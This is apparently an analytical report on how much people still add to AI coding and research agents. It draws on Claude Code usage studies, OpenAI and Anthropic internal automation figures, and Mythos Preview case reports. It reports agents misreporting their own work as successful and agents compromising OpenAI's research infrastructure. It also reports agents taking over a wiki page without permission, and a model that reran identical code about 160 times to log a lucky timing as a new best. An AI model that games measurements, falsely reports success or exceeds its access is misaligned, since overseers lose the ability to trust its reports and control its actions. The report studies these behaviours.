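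Success rises most between novice and intermediate, and only modestly after that. One explanation is that users mainly need to know enough to say what they want and recognize a wrong answer. Another is that experts set harder goals, which would hold down their success rate because success is measured by whether users achieved what they set out to do. Knowing how to program seems to matter less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else, and that gap stayed about the same over the seven months.

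Everyone in the study used Claude, so the comparison comes closer to measuring human contribution than the uplift studies do, but it still shows only how much more some people add than others. If Claude would have reached verified success in 15% of cases with no help after the first message, novices added nothing and the better users added 13 to 18 percentage points. If it would have reached verified success in 25%, novices made the results worse.

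### Whether the model inferred expertise from success

The more serious problem is that the model rated expertise after reading the whole transcript, including how the session ended. Imagine two equally knowledgeable users who make the same request. Claude does well for one, who then asks for a few precise refinements. For the other, it misreads the code and fails repeatedly, until the user just types "still broken". The second user then gets a lower expertise rating because of the failure, even though a lack of expertise didn't cause it.

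The controls adjust for the task, so they can't remove this bias in the rating. Some behavior also affects both measures. People who write clearly, for example, may be rated as more expert and may also be more likely to confirm that the work succeeded. Anthropic suspects something similar happens with managers, who had the highest verified success of any occupation, slightly above software engineers.

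Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns researchers about such ratings. If Claude has to judge every conversation, it will do so even when it has little evidence. A typical Claude Code session contains only about four user messages, which often give little evidence of expertise.

A better test would have one model rate expertise from the user's first message alone and another judge the finished work without seeing the conversation. If the gap remained, the outcome's influence on the rating could not explain it. Knowledgeable users plausibly get better results, but the size of their advantage will remain uncertain until someone runs such a test.

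### Approving less and interrupting more

Users also let Claude act without asking permission more often as they gain experience, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions.

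Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn is the work Claude does between receiving a message and stopping. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It also notes that experienced users may be doing harder tasks, and that the default settings push new users toward approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions may also have always been different from those who give up after ten.

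Longer turns may also explain why experienced users interrupt 9% of turns and new users 5%. In Anthropic's June study, each message led to about five actions in novices' sessions and 12 in experts'. If new and experienced users differ by as much, experienced users would interrupt less often for the amount of work Claude does, at 0.75 times per 100 actions compared with 1 for new users.

Approvals probably contributed little. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, which is one reason the company no longer makes manual approval the default on several plans. Refusing the other 3% could still prevent serious damage. But in Wu and colleagues' survey, even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

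Interruptions also make up only a small share of people's corrections. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs, most of them using Claude Code. The developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work in another 45.7%, usually by correcting it or reporting a failure after it had stopped.

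### Why people interrupt and why the agent stops

Anthropic had Claude identify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and the reasons Claude stopped in 500,000 completed turns. Claude grouped similar reasons, and the researchers merged some of the groups by hand. The table lists the most common reasons. The last column is an interpretation that wasn't part of Anthropic's analysis.

| Who stopped the work | Reason | Share | Closest human input |
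|---|---|---|---|
| User | To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Context, grounding check or premise correction |
| User | Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | Prioritization |
| User | Had enough help to continue alone | 7% | None |
| User | Wanted to take the next step, such as testing or deployment | 7% | Grounding check or responsibility |
| User | Changed the requirements | 5% | Setting the goal |
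| Claude | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Taste, prioritization or context |
| Claude | To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Grounding check |
| Claude | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Goal or context |
| Claude | To request passwords or other access | 12% | None |
| Claude | To get approval before acting | 11% | Responsibility |

The largest group of interruptions combines several kinds of input that would be useful to separate. It includes both telling Claude about an undocumented rule, which supplies context, and pointing out that it is investigating the wrong program, which corrects a premise. Many of the other stops need little judgment. A time limit could end some of the runs in which Claude hangs. A third of Claude's own stops were requests for test results, diagnostic information or access, and it might not need to ask if it could run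 the tests and log in itself.

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This suggests that it has some sense of when it is uncertain, though Anthropic cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification, but the studies cover different users and agents and may define questions differently.

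Taste is not among the reasons for interrupting, but Claude offered the user a choice in 35% of its own stops, and some of those choices may have depended on taste. The logs don't show how often the user's choice was better than the one Claude would have made.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a finer classification, based on 20,574 sessions, including some from an earlier release of SWE-chat. A model identified episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and a second pass discarded almost half of these for lack of evidence. That left 16,118 episodes, some of which fit more than one category.

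In 38% of the episodes, the agent had broken an explicit instruction. The developer often had to repeat the instruction, so a program that checked the work against the instructions might have done as well. In 27%, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, often because the request was vague. In 23%, it had misreported its own work, for example by saying that a feature worked when it didn't. Developers discovered this by trying the feature, which is a grounding check. In another 12%, the agent had misdiagnosed the technical problem. Premise corrections would be most useful in these episodes.

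Wu and colleagues' survey had similar results. Developers most often said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only about a third mentioned risky commands.

Tang and colleagues also report that 91% of the problems whose resolution was visible needed the developer to push back. This figure is not strong evidence that agents depend on people, because it follows largely from how the study selected its cases. The study counted a problem only if a developer had objected, so it excluded most mistakes that agents noticed and fixed by themselves. The resolution was also visible in only 9% of episodes.

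Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of these episodes per user message fell, while broken instructions and false reports of success made up a growing share of them. The growth in the share of false reports is less certain, because it isn't statistically significant when Tang and colleagues analyze code editors and command-line tools separately. If that increase is real, people are correcting agents less often, but more of their remaining work is checking whether agents' accounts of what they did are true.

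### Where work piles up when code is cheap

If people are still needed to check and choose, writing code faster should leave more work waiting at those stages. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes to a project's code.

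The average number per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double. Other things had changed at the company as well, so He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier record and with colleagues in the same month:

log y = α + μ + β₁A + β₂ log(1 + C) + ε

Here y is a developer's pull requests in a month, α is that developer's usual level, and μ covers anything that affected all developers that month. A is 1 if the developer used AI that month and 0 otherwise, C is the number of lines AI had written for them by the end of the previous month, and ε is the remaining variation. By April 2026, the two AI terms added up to 0.38, which multiplies pull requests by exp(0.38), or 1.46. Starting to use AI accounted for about 12%, and the rest grew with use. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, so 1.46 is not a firm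 estimate of AI's effect.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, because the company also had more developers, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The table applies these percentages to the growth in volume, with early 2025 set to 100.

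| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 |
| With a written comment from a person | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by a person in any way | 89 | 211 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

Written comments grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers, so reviewers were still commenting about as often as before. Most of the additional work went to automated review or received a person's approval without comment. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that agents produce.

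A much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), finds that the gains shrink on the way to finished software. It uses data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each developer who started using an AI tool was matched with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The figures below are for developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work unattended.

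| Measure | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with new effort, such as review. If AI multiplies the earlier output by A and the effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

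G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ is how strongly the stage initially depends on the earlier output, and σ is how easily more of that output can replace effort at the next stage. They estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3 and means that earlier output and effort are hard to substitute for each other. If θ were 0.5, an invented value, 2.8 times as much code would produce only 1.24 times as much at the next stage, and even unlimited code would produce only 1.26 times as much. If σ were close to 1 instead, 2.8 times as much code would produce about 1.67 times as much.

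The model shows how a human bottleneck could produce this pattern, but it doesn't establish that one did. Demirer and colleagues assume that later stages depend on human effort and estimate σ from how quickly the gains shrink, so the value of 0.25 describes the drop and isn't independent evidence of its cause. The measures also count different things. A developer who adds ten features to one project makes many more commits without working on more projects, and a release with ten new features counts the same as a release with one.

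### Necessary judgment or slow adaptation

The delays could mean that people are supplying judgment that AI can't replace, or that organizations haven't yet changed rules they made when code was expensive to produce. The company in He and colleagues' study offers some evidence because it changed how it reviewed code. People looked at a much smaller share of the changes, but the share that developers later had to undo didn't rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If human reviewers had been catching many serious mistakes that automated review missed, more of those mistakes would probably have surfaced once people reviewed less. Some of the human review was therefore probably unnecessary, at least once automated review was in place.

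That conclusion doesn't extend to all review. Reviewers may have kept their attention on the riskiest changes, and some faults take a long time to cause trouble. Baumann and colleagues ran an automated security scanner on the code in their dataset. When agents had written more than 99% of the committed code, it had about 3.2 times as many new security weaknesses per line as code that people and agents wrote together. This doesn't prove that human involvement made the difference, because people may take less care with projects they hand over entirely. But developers could easily go months without undoing a change that introduced such a weakness.

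Developers at the company produced about 1.5 times as much after three months with AI and twice as much after nine. This gradual growth may reflect slow adaptation, but better models came out during the same period, and He and colleagues couldn't separate their effect from that of growing experience. When they tested a month without a new model, they found a jump in output as large as those for the real releases.

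Output also rose by about 44% in code projects started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where the increase could be due to chance. Older code may depend more on unwritten knowledge, which would fit the 2025 trial in which AI slowed experienced developers. The newer projects also used more modern technology, which may suit AI better.

Some of the delay may be unrelated to how people produce software. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications in most of the four large marketplaces they examined, but total use of new applications in their first three months hadn't increased in any of the four marketplaces. The additional applications may not be very good, in which case better judgment about what to build could help. Users may also need time to find and adopt them.

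The evidence for slow adaptation is strongest for routine code review, because a company replaced much of it and saw no sudden drop in quality. Neither field study offers a similar test for decisions about what to build and when to release it, because people kept making those decisions throughout.

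## Research work inside OpenAI and Anthropic

If people are becoming less necessary to long technical projects, the change should appear early at the companies that build the agents, because their researchers get new models before customers do and can run many more of them at once. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on how their staff work with agents on AI research and ordinary software. The figures include some evidence on whether people or agents are better at choosing what to try next. But the figures don't come from randomized experiments, and each company relied heavily on its own models to grade the work.

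### Agent time and human time

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the ratio is 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. The count includes subagents, which an agent launches to handle parts of its task. If a researcher's agent launches three subagents and all four run for two hours, they add up to one agent-workday, even if they produce nothing useful.

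People supplied about a quarter of the combined hours in August, though their share of the results may have been different. The ratio is more useful for calculating the most supervision they could have provided. A researcher who spent the whole workday watching agents could have given each eight hours of agent work about two hours and 35 minutes of attention. By October, agents were running for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). By the same calculation, the maximum was then one hour and 24 minutes, and the actual figure must be lower because researchers also do other work.

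Use also varies widely among researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while those of a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

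The number of experiments hasn't risen as much as agent time. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more computing power then than in 2025. In November, Grendel1209 (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, pointed out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that agent use had grown about tenfold since July while experiments per researcher had nearly leveled off. Computing power may limit the number of experiments, or the agents may be spending the time on debugging and analysis. In either case, agents' running time is a poor measure of how much research gets done.

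### What the agents' output is for

To see which parts of research the agents were doing, OpenAI sorted their output using a six-phase classification of AI research from the research group Epoch AI. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Phase | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Drop a training method that has stopped improving |
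| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Propose a new way to filter training data |
| Build | Code and datasets | Write the filter |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models | Train a small model on the filtered data |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Find out why the new model is worse at arithmetic |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Write up the result for the team |

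OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In January, most output went into research and infrastructure code. By August, output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a very small share of the total.

Planning's small share of agents' output fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities, but it is weak evidence because planning takes few words. An agent might write 50,000 tokens of code to test an idea and then recommend in one sentence that the team abandon it. If the researcher agrees, the agent has largely made the decision, even though almost none of its output was planning. The small share also doesn't show whether agents plan badly or researchers seldom ask them to plan.

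Some of the year's most important human decisions required very little writing. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training runs depended on. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Measures of how well agents complete their tasks would not capture the value of deciding to stop them.

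There is better evidence that agents are replacing the technical help researchers used to get from each other. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours where colleagues could bring broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours. Researchers also posted less in one of the main internal technical support channels, and OpenAI doesn't believe they had moved to another channel staffed by people. The agents' answers may not always be as good as a colleague's, but researchers increasingly chose not to ask colleagues even when they still could.

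### How OpenAI counts successes and interventions

OpenAI also estimated how often agents succeed at what researchers ask of them. It used an AI system, which it calls an agentic classifier, to judge how each task turned out in a random 2% of conversations from January to July. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need for them. When METR used a model to make similar estimates from its staff's transcripts, they were mostly too high, so some of OpenAI's "four-to-eight-hour" tasks may be shorter.

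OpenAI left out tasks when the classifier couldn't determine whether they had succeeded. If 30 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 30 clearly failed and 40 were uncertain, the published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. It would probably be below 50%, because the agent can often check its own work on tasks that a classifier can easily judge. The excluded tasks probably include many that depend on taste, where people might have more to add.

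Success rates for tasks of various lengths generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks.

That conclusion may be right, but the interventions don't establish it, because people also step in when an agent doesn't need them. If 30 of 50 successful tasks involved an intervention, the agent might have failed at all 30 without help, or at none. OpenAI's figure is therefore consistent with a large human contribution during the run but doesn't show that there was one.

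In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the definition allows for human direction, the announcement is consistent with most successful four-to-eight-hour tasks having needed human help.

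### The November figures

OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026) on 18 November. Its main estimate is the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes gives this share for two lengths of task.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This number is more useful than the September one because it sets a lower limit on what the agents could do alone. If the estimates are right, agents given the same two-to-four-hour tasks and the same opening instructions would have completed at least 46% of them unattended. The other 54% includes both tasks that failed and tasks that succeeded with help, so people stepping in could have added at most 54 percentage points. For the longer tasks, the limit is 65 points.

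The figures can also rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose an agent could finish 60 of 100 tasks alone, but researchers interrupt half of those 60 runs out of caution, so only 30 count as completed without intervention. If the researchers later interrupt only a quarter of the 60, the count rises to 45. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, where each researcher was supervising many more agents by October and had less attention for each.

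OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed what they delegate. Between August and mid-October, agents completed without intervention 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the inference and serving code that runs a finished model for its users. If one fifth of a hypothetical team's requests were for monitoring and the rest were for inference code, the overall rate would be 36%. If the monitoring share doubled to two fifths, the rate would rise to 47%, even though the agents had become no better at either job. Monitoring was one of the categories that grew most in the first half of the year. But researchers were also delegating more high-level work, which would tend to lower the rate.

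Even so, much of the increase is probably real, because METR's separate measurements predict a similar one. METR's horizons have recently doubled about every 3.6 months, or nearly twice between March and October. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier, that multiplies the odds of success by about 3.2. Success rates of 23% and 13% in March would therefore rise to 49% and 32% in October, compared with OpenAI's 46% and 35%. The match could be partly luck, since changes in delegation and supervision may have offset each other.

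The rates are much lower than METR's results would suggest. On METR's curve, an agent with a 40-hour horizon should complete about 90% of three-hour tasks. But METR's tasks are well specified, and nobody interrupts the agent. OpenAI's include whatever researchers happened to need, and a task isn't counted as a success if someone intervenes even once. The gap between 46% and 90% therefore reflects both the difficulty of real work and people's habit of stepping in.

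For the same reason, the 25% for inference code doesn't mean that agents failed at the other 75%. Some of those tasks may have succeeded after a researcher corrected the agent, although Udinmwen (2026), writing for the technology site TechRadar, describes them as failures. The difference between the two kinds of work is still large enough to matter. An agent monitoring a training run gets a steady stream of measurements and mostly has to notice when something looks wrong. Inference code has to be correct, run very fast on particular hardware, and fit into a system whose requirements may not all be written down. Researchers may also inspect such code more closely because mistakes in it reach customers. The figures don't show how much each of these factors contributes to the difference.

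### What OpenAI's researchers think people still add

OpenAI also interviewed some of its researchers. The Rundown AI reports that they criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop" (careless, low-quality output). When OpenAI asked about certain ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. One researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would last.

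These accounts at least concern taste and the choice of research directions, which the success rates can't measure. They suggest that agents contributed more to the ideas behind the later model. It is hard to say how much more, because "helped generate" could mean that an agent proposed the central idea or that it ran the analysis that led a person to it.

In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. EconoTimes reports that the median answer for giving up computing power was 30%. Researchers evidently value agents highly, but the survey measured uplift, meaning how much agents add to the work of a team. A team that gave up 40% of its people would still have 60% to direct the agents, and the researchers might have answered very differently if asked what the agents would be worth with nobody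 left.

### Anthropic's success rate on open-ended tasks

Anthropic published comparable data in its June essay *When AI builds itself*, which also includes the poll where staff estimated a fourfold productivity gain. A Claude model graded Claude Code sessions at the company and sorted the tasks into four levels, from trivial to open-ended. Anthropic describes open-ended tasks as having no clear specification, with the engineer unsure what the answer will look like. A session counted as successful only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The success rate on open-ended tasks rose from about 26% in late 2025 to 76% six months later, in May 2026.

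In one such task, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time on the running jobs until it found an obscure debugging option that was causing the crashes. It then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, compared with the two or three days Anthropic would normally expect. The engineer noticed that the problem was worth solving and provided access, but didn't have to suggest a method.

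Claude could check its own work in this case by seeing whether the jobs still crashed. On more open-ended tasks, a success without corrections may only mean that nobody noticed a mistake. The model that graded METR's transcripts had a similar weakness. The success rate could also rise if Anthropic's engineers check Claude's work less as they come to trust it more. Anthropic also notes that the rate can fluctuate in the short term as people change what they work on. A 50-point increase in six months is probably too large for these effects to explain fully.

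### Who wrote the code

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was merging into its codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The figure of over 90% in the headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* is a different estimate, from the company's leadership, that includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is conservative, because Anthropic's records can't always identify Claude's code and other programs generated some of the remaining lines.

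Neither percentage measures how much people contribute. An engineer who decides what a program should do, rejects two designs and lets Claude write the third has written no code, but may be the reason the program is useful. An engineer who writes half of a routine program by hand may have added nothing that Claude couldn't have. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

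A test that Anthropic repeats with each new model better shows what the agents can do alone. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. An ordinary researcher may have little left to add on a job like this, where the goal and the measure of success are already set. Anthropic thinks the large remaining gap is in judging which goals to choose.

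### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tried to measure a smaller part of that judgment, the choice of what to do next in an investigation. It used Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why training kept crashing or why a benchmark score was low. From these it picked 129 moments when the researcher followed a lead that took the work off course for a while.

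Anthropic then showed a model only the work from before the detour and asked what it would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the whole session had turned out, judged whether that answer or the researcher's actual next step was better. The best model in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time.

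This doesn't mean that Mythos Preview had better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic picked the moments because the researcher had chosen badly, so even a worse decision-maker could do well on them. Suppose a researcher chooses badly at 200 of 1,000 decisions, a model chooses badly at 400, and their mistakes are unrelated. The model would choose well at 120 of the researcher's 200 bad decisions, or 60%, so it would look better than the researcher in a test limited to those. But it would choose badly at 320 of the 800 decisions the researcher got right.

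Anthropic makes the same point about the comparison. A footnote to the essay adds that on 127 occasions when the researcher's next move had already been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a fifth of all decisions were detours, with a rate of 64%, and the rest were strong moves, with a rate of 20%, the model would have the better suggestion about 29% of the time. Detours would have to make up more than two thirds of all decisions for that figure to exceed 50%. This calculation is rough because most real decisions are probably neither clear detours nor especially strong, and the 20% isn't specifically for Mythos Preview.

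Anthropic ran the second set to check whether the judge was biased. If the judge, a Claude model, simply favored Claude's suggestions, it would have favored them there too, so the result makes a strong bias of that kind unlikely. Hindsight remains a problem because the judge had information about how well the researcher's choice had worked, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion. The judge could easily overrate the untested idea when the researcher's choice had led to a detour, which would raise the models' score on the first set, and underrate it when the choice had succeeded, which would lower their score on the second.

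The trend is more convincing than either percentage alone. Every model faced the same 129 moments and the same human choices, so the way Anthropic selected them can't by itself explain why one model did better than another. The rise from 51% to 64% is an increase from about 66 moments to 83. Each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

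The selection may still have somewhat favored newer models. The researchers were working with Claude when they took the detours, and may sometimes have been following its advice. If so, the test overrepresents moments when the model they were using was wrong, and that model would probably repeat its mistakes. A newer model that made just as many mistakes, but different ones, would have an advantage.

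The test also covers just one step at a time. By the time of each detour, a researcher had already chosen the problem, and the model could read everything found in the session by then. A fairer test would pick moments at random and carry out both next steps in copies of the same session.

The same selection problem affects Anthropic's evidence on code review. Anthropic looked at the bugs that had caused earlier incidents on claude.ai and estimates that Claude would have spotted roughly one in three of them if it had automatically reviewed every change. All of these bugs had reached users, so people had already missed them. The estimate is a good reason to add an automated reviewer, but not to remove the human one, because it leaves out any bugs that people caught and Claude would have missed.

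### Comparing the two companies

OpenAI grouped tasks by the time a person would need, while Anthropic grouped them by how open-ended they were, so the 76% and 46% don't show that Claude is the better research agent. An open-ended problem might take a person only 20 minutes. The figures also come from different months, models and researchers.

The companies also seem to treat unclear outcomes differently. OpenAI left them out of its September figures, while Anthropic required clear success. Suppose that of 100 tasks with no interventions, 40 clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain. OpenAI's September method would give a success rate of 67%. Anthropic's would give 40% if it counts uncertain sessions as failures, as its definition suggests. OpenAI's November measure, however, excludes every task with an intervention, while Anthropic's excludes only sessions that needed a correction.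 A researcher who interrupts to add a new request has intervened but hasn't necessarily corrected anything.

In September, Anthropic introduced a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which aims to show how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, but it did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

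Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The Rundown AI gives an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The engineer's approval may have prevented a serious mistake or been a formality.

The 26% in August and the 76% success rate in May measure different things. The success rate covers only sessions in which someone chose to give Claude a task, and one session may be a small part of a larger job. The index is meant to cover all of the company's model development, including work that people do themselves rather than give to Claude. An agent can therefore succeed at most of the tasks people give it while people still lead most of the work.

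### What the companies have to gain

Both companies are reporting on themselves, and both profit if people believe their agents can do valuable research. OpenAI reused the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an essay about how its products make more work worth doing for businesses. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI.

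The companies also have reasons to emphasize that people remain in charge. Fortune (2026) reported that, just before OpenAI's September account, evidence had emerged that OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had failed to disclose this. Claims of rapid automation are more reassuring if people still set priorities and judge results. Commercial and political pressures may therefore encourage the companies to exaggerate both what agents can do and how firmly people direct them.

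The reports include unflattering results, such as the 25% for inference code and the 20% in Anthropic's footnote, and both companies discuss weaknesses in their methods. That makes deliberate distortion less likely, but outsiders can't check the transcripts or the grading. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access to its systems and data. It has already let METR investigate how much AI is speeding up its research, though METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

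Both companies could make their figures more useful without revealing research secrets. They could publish the share of delegated tasks that agents completed alone, the share completed with human help, the share that failed and the share with an unclear outcome. Readers could then see how much of the 54% that OpenAI's agents didn't finish alone was finished with human help, and how much was never finished.

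## Case reports: mistakes that a person caught

Success rates and intervention counts don't show what an agent got wrong, what a person said to correct it, or how much that person needed to know. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, gives some of these details for three failures. Anthropic included them to explain why it thought the model wasn't close to replacing its research staff, even though the model had passed nearly all of the company's automated research tests.

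The cases come from reports that staff had filed about problems with Claude. Anthropic used Claude to search the reports for failures that seemed representative and were easy to share, and people checked the selection. Such cases are a good way to learn how a model fails and what kind of remark corrects it. They can't show how often the model fails, because nobody counted the sessions that went well, and they leave out errors that the user also missed. They probably also favor simple mistakes, such as not running a test, because these can be shown in a short excerpt. Showing that a model chose the wrong project would take many pages.

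### A tutorial full of errors and a training run that hadn't finished

In the longest case, a user asked the model for a tutorial on adapting optimizations for GPUs, the chips most often used to train AI, to a different kind of chip. The model wrote a long web page with interactive figures. Problems emerged at four points over the next 38 turns.

The tutorial's central argument was irrelevant because Anthropic's production models used a different solution. The model had read the chip's low-level code but hadn't checked what production used. The person who pointed this out made a premise correction, which took inside knowledge of how the production models work. But the model could have looked this up, so an instruction to compare each technique with the production code might also have caught the mistake.

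Later, the user asked why a statement in the tutorial was true. The model reworked the reasoning from first principles and admitted that the statement was wrong. The question gave no hint of the answer, but the user had to pick that statement out of a long document.

The user also asked for a "triple-check", which took no expertise. The model found four more errors, including a function that doesn't exist and a diagram with its stages in the wrong order. Running the tutorial's code would have exposed the invented function, but probably not the faulty diagram.

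The model reported that a training run had completed, with 100% of its target reached. The user doubted this, and when the model rechecked the number, it found that it had mistaken the target for the progress. The loss, a measure of error that falls during training, was also too high for a finished run. Someone with a little experience of such runs could have had the same doubt, and a simple program could have caught the mistake by comparing the steps completed with the steps planned.

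The user twice made a general request for fact-checking and still found errors afterwards, but the model corrected itself each time the user questioned a specific claim. So a script that told the model to check everything would have caught only some of these mistakes.

### A question that one request could settle

In another session, a user and the model were simplifying some in-house software for running agents. Whenever a background job finished, the software added its result to the conversation as a user message, followed by a dummy assistant reply. The user suspected the dummy replies were unnecessary. That depended on whether Anthropic's API, which programs use to send messages to Claude, would reject two user messages in a row.

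The model agreed that the API accepts consecutive user messages, and said that the dummy replies were probably there to make caching more efficient. It then reversed its answer, apparently because the user had questioned the part about caching, and said that the API requires strict alternation and returns an error otherwise. Its reasoning relied on a passage of outdated documentation that it recalled from memory. When the user wrote "can you test this", the model sent two user messages in a row, once through a software library and once directly, and both requests succeeded.

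The model then wrote that it had been wrong on all counts, which was also untrue. Its first answer had been right about the API and wrong only about the purpose of the dummy replies. It had abandoned the correct answer about the API after reconsidering without new evidence, and the test corrected that mistake.

The user contributed by asking for a quick test of the model's claim. They only had to realize that such a test was possible, without knowing the answer or noticing that the model had contradicted itself. A standing instruction to test claims about software before stating them might have made the user's request unnecessary. A second model reviewing the work might have missed the error, because it could have been trained on the same outdated documentation.

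### Measuring the same code until it looked faster

The third case involves a model that was supposed to make a program run faster. After it had finished optimizing, it ran about 160 more experiments in which it timed identical code again to try to get a better result. It labeled most of them with some variant of "grind". In its notes, it put the stable median at about 7.58 microseconds and described the method as "same code, lucky measurement", but it still recorded a time of 7.473 microseconds as a new best.

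That record was 1.4% below the median, or about two standard deviations. If the timings follow a normal distribution, each run has about a 2.3% chance of being at least that fast. The chance that this happens at least once in 160 runs is

1 − (1 − 0.023)¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.98

so the model was almost certain to get such a record without improving anything.

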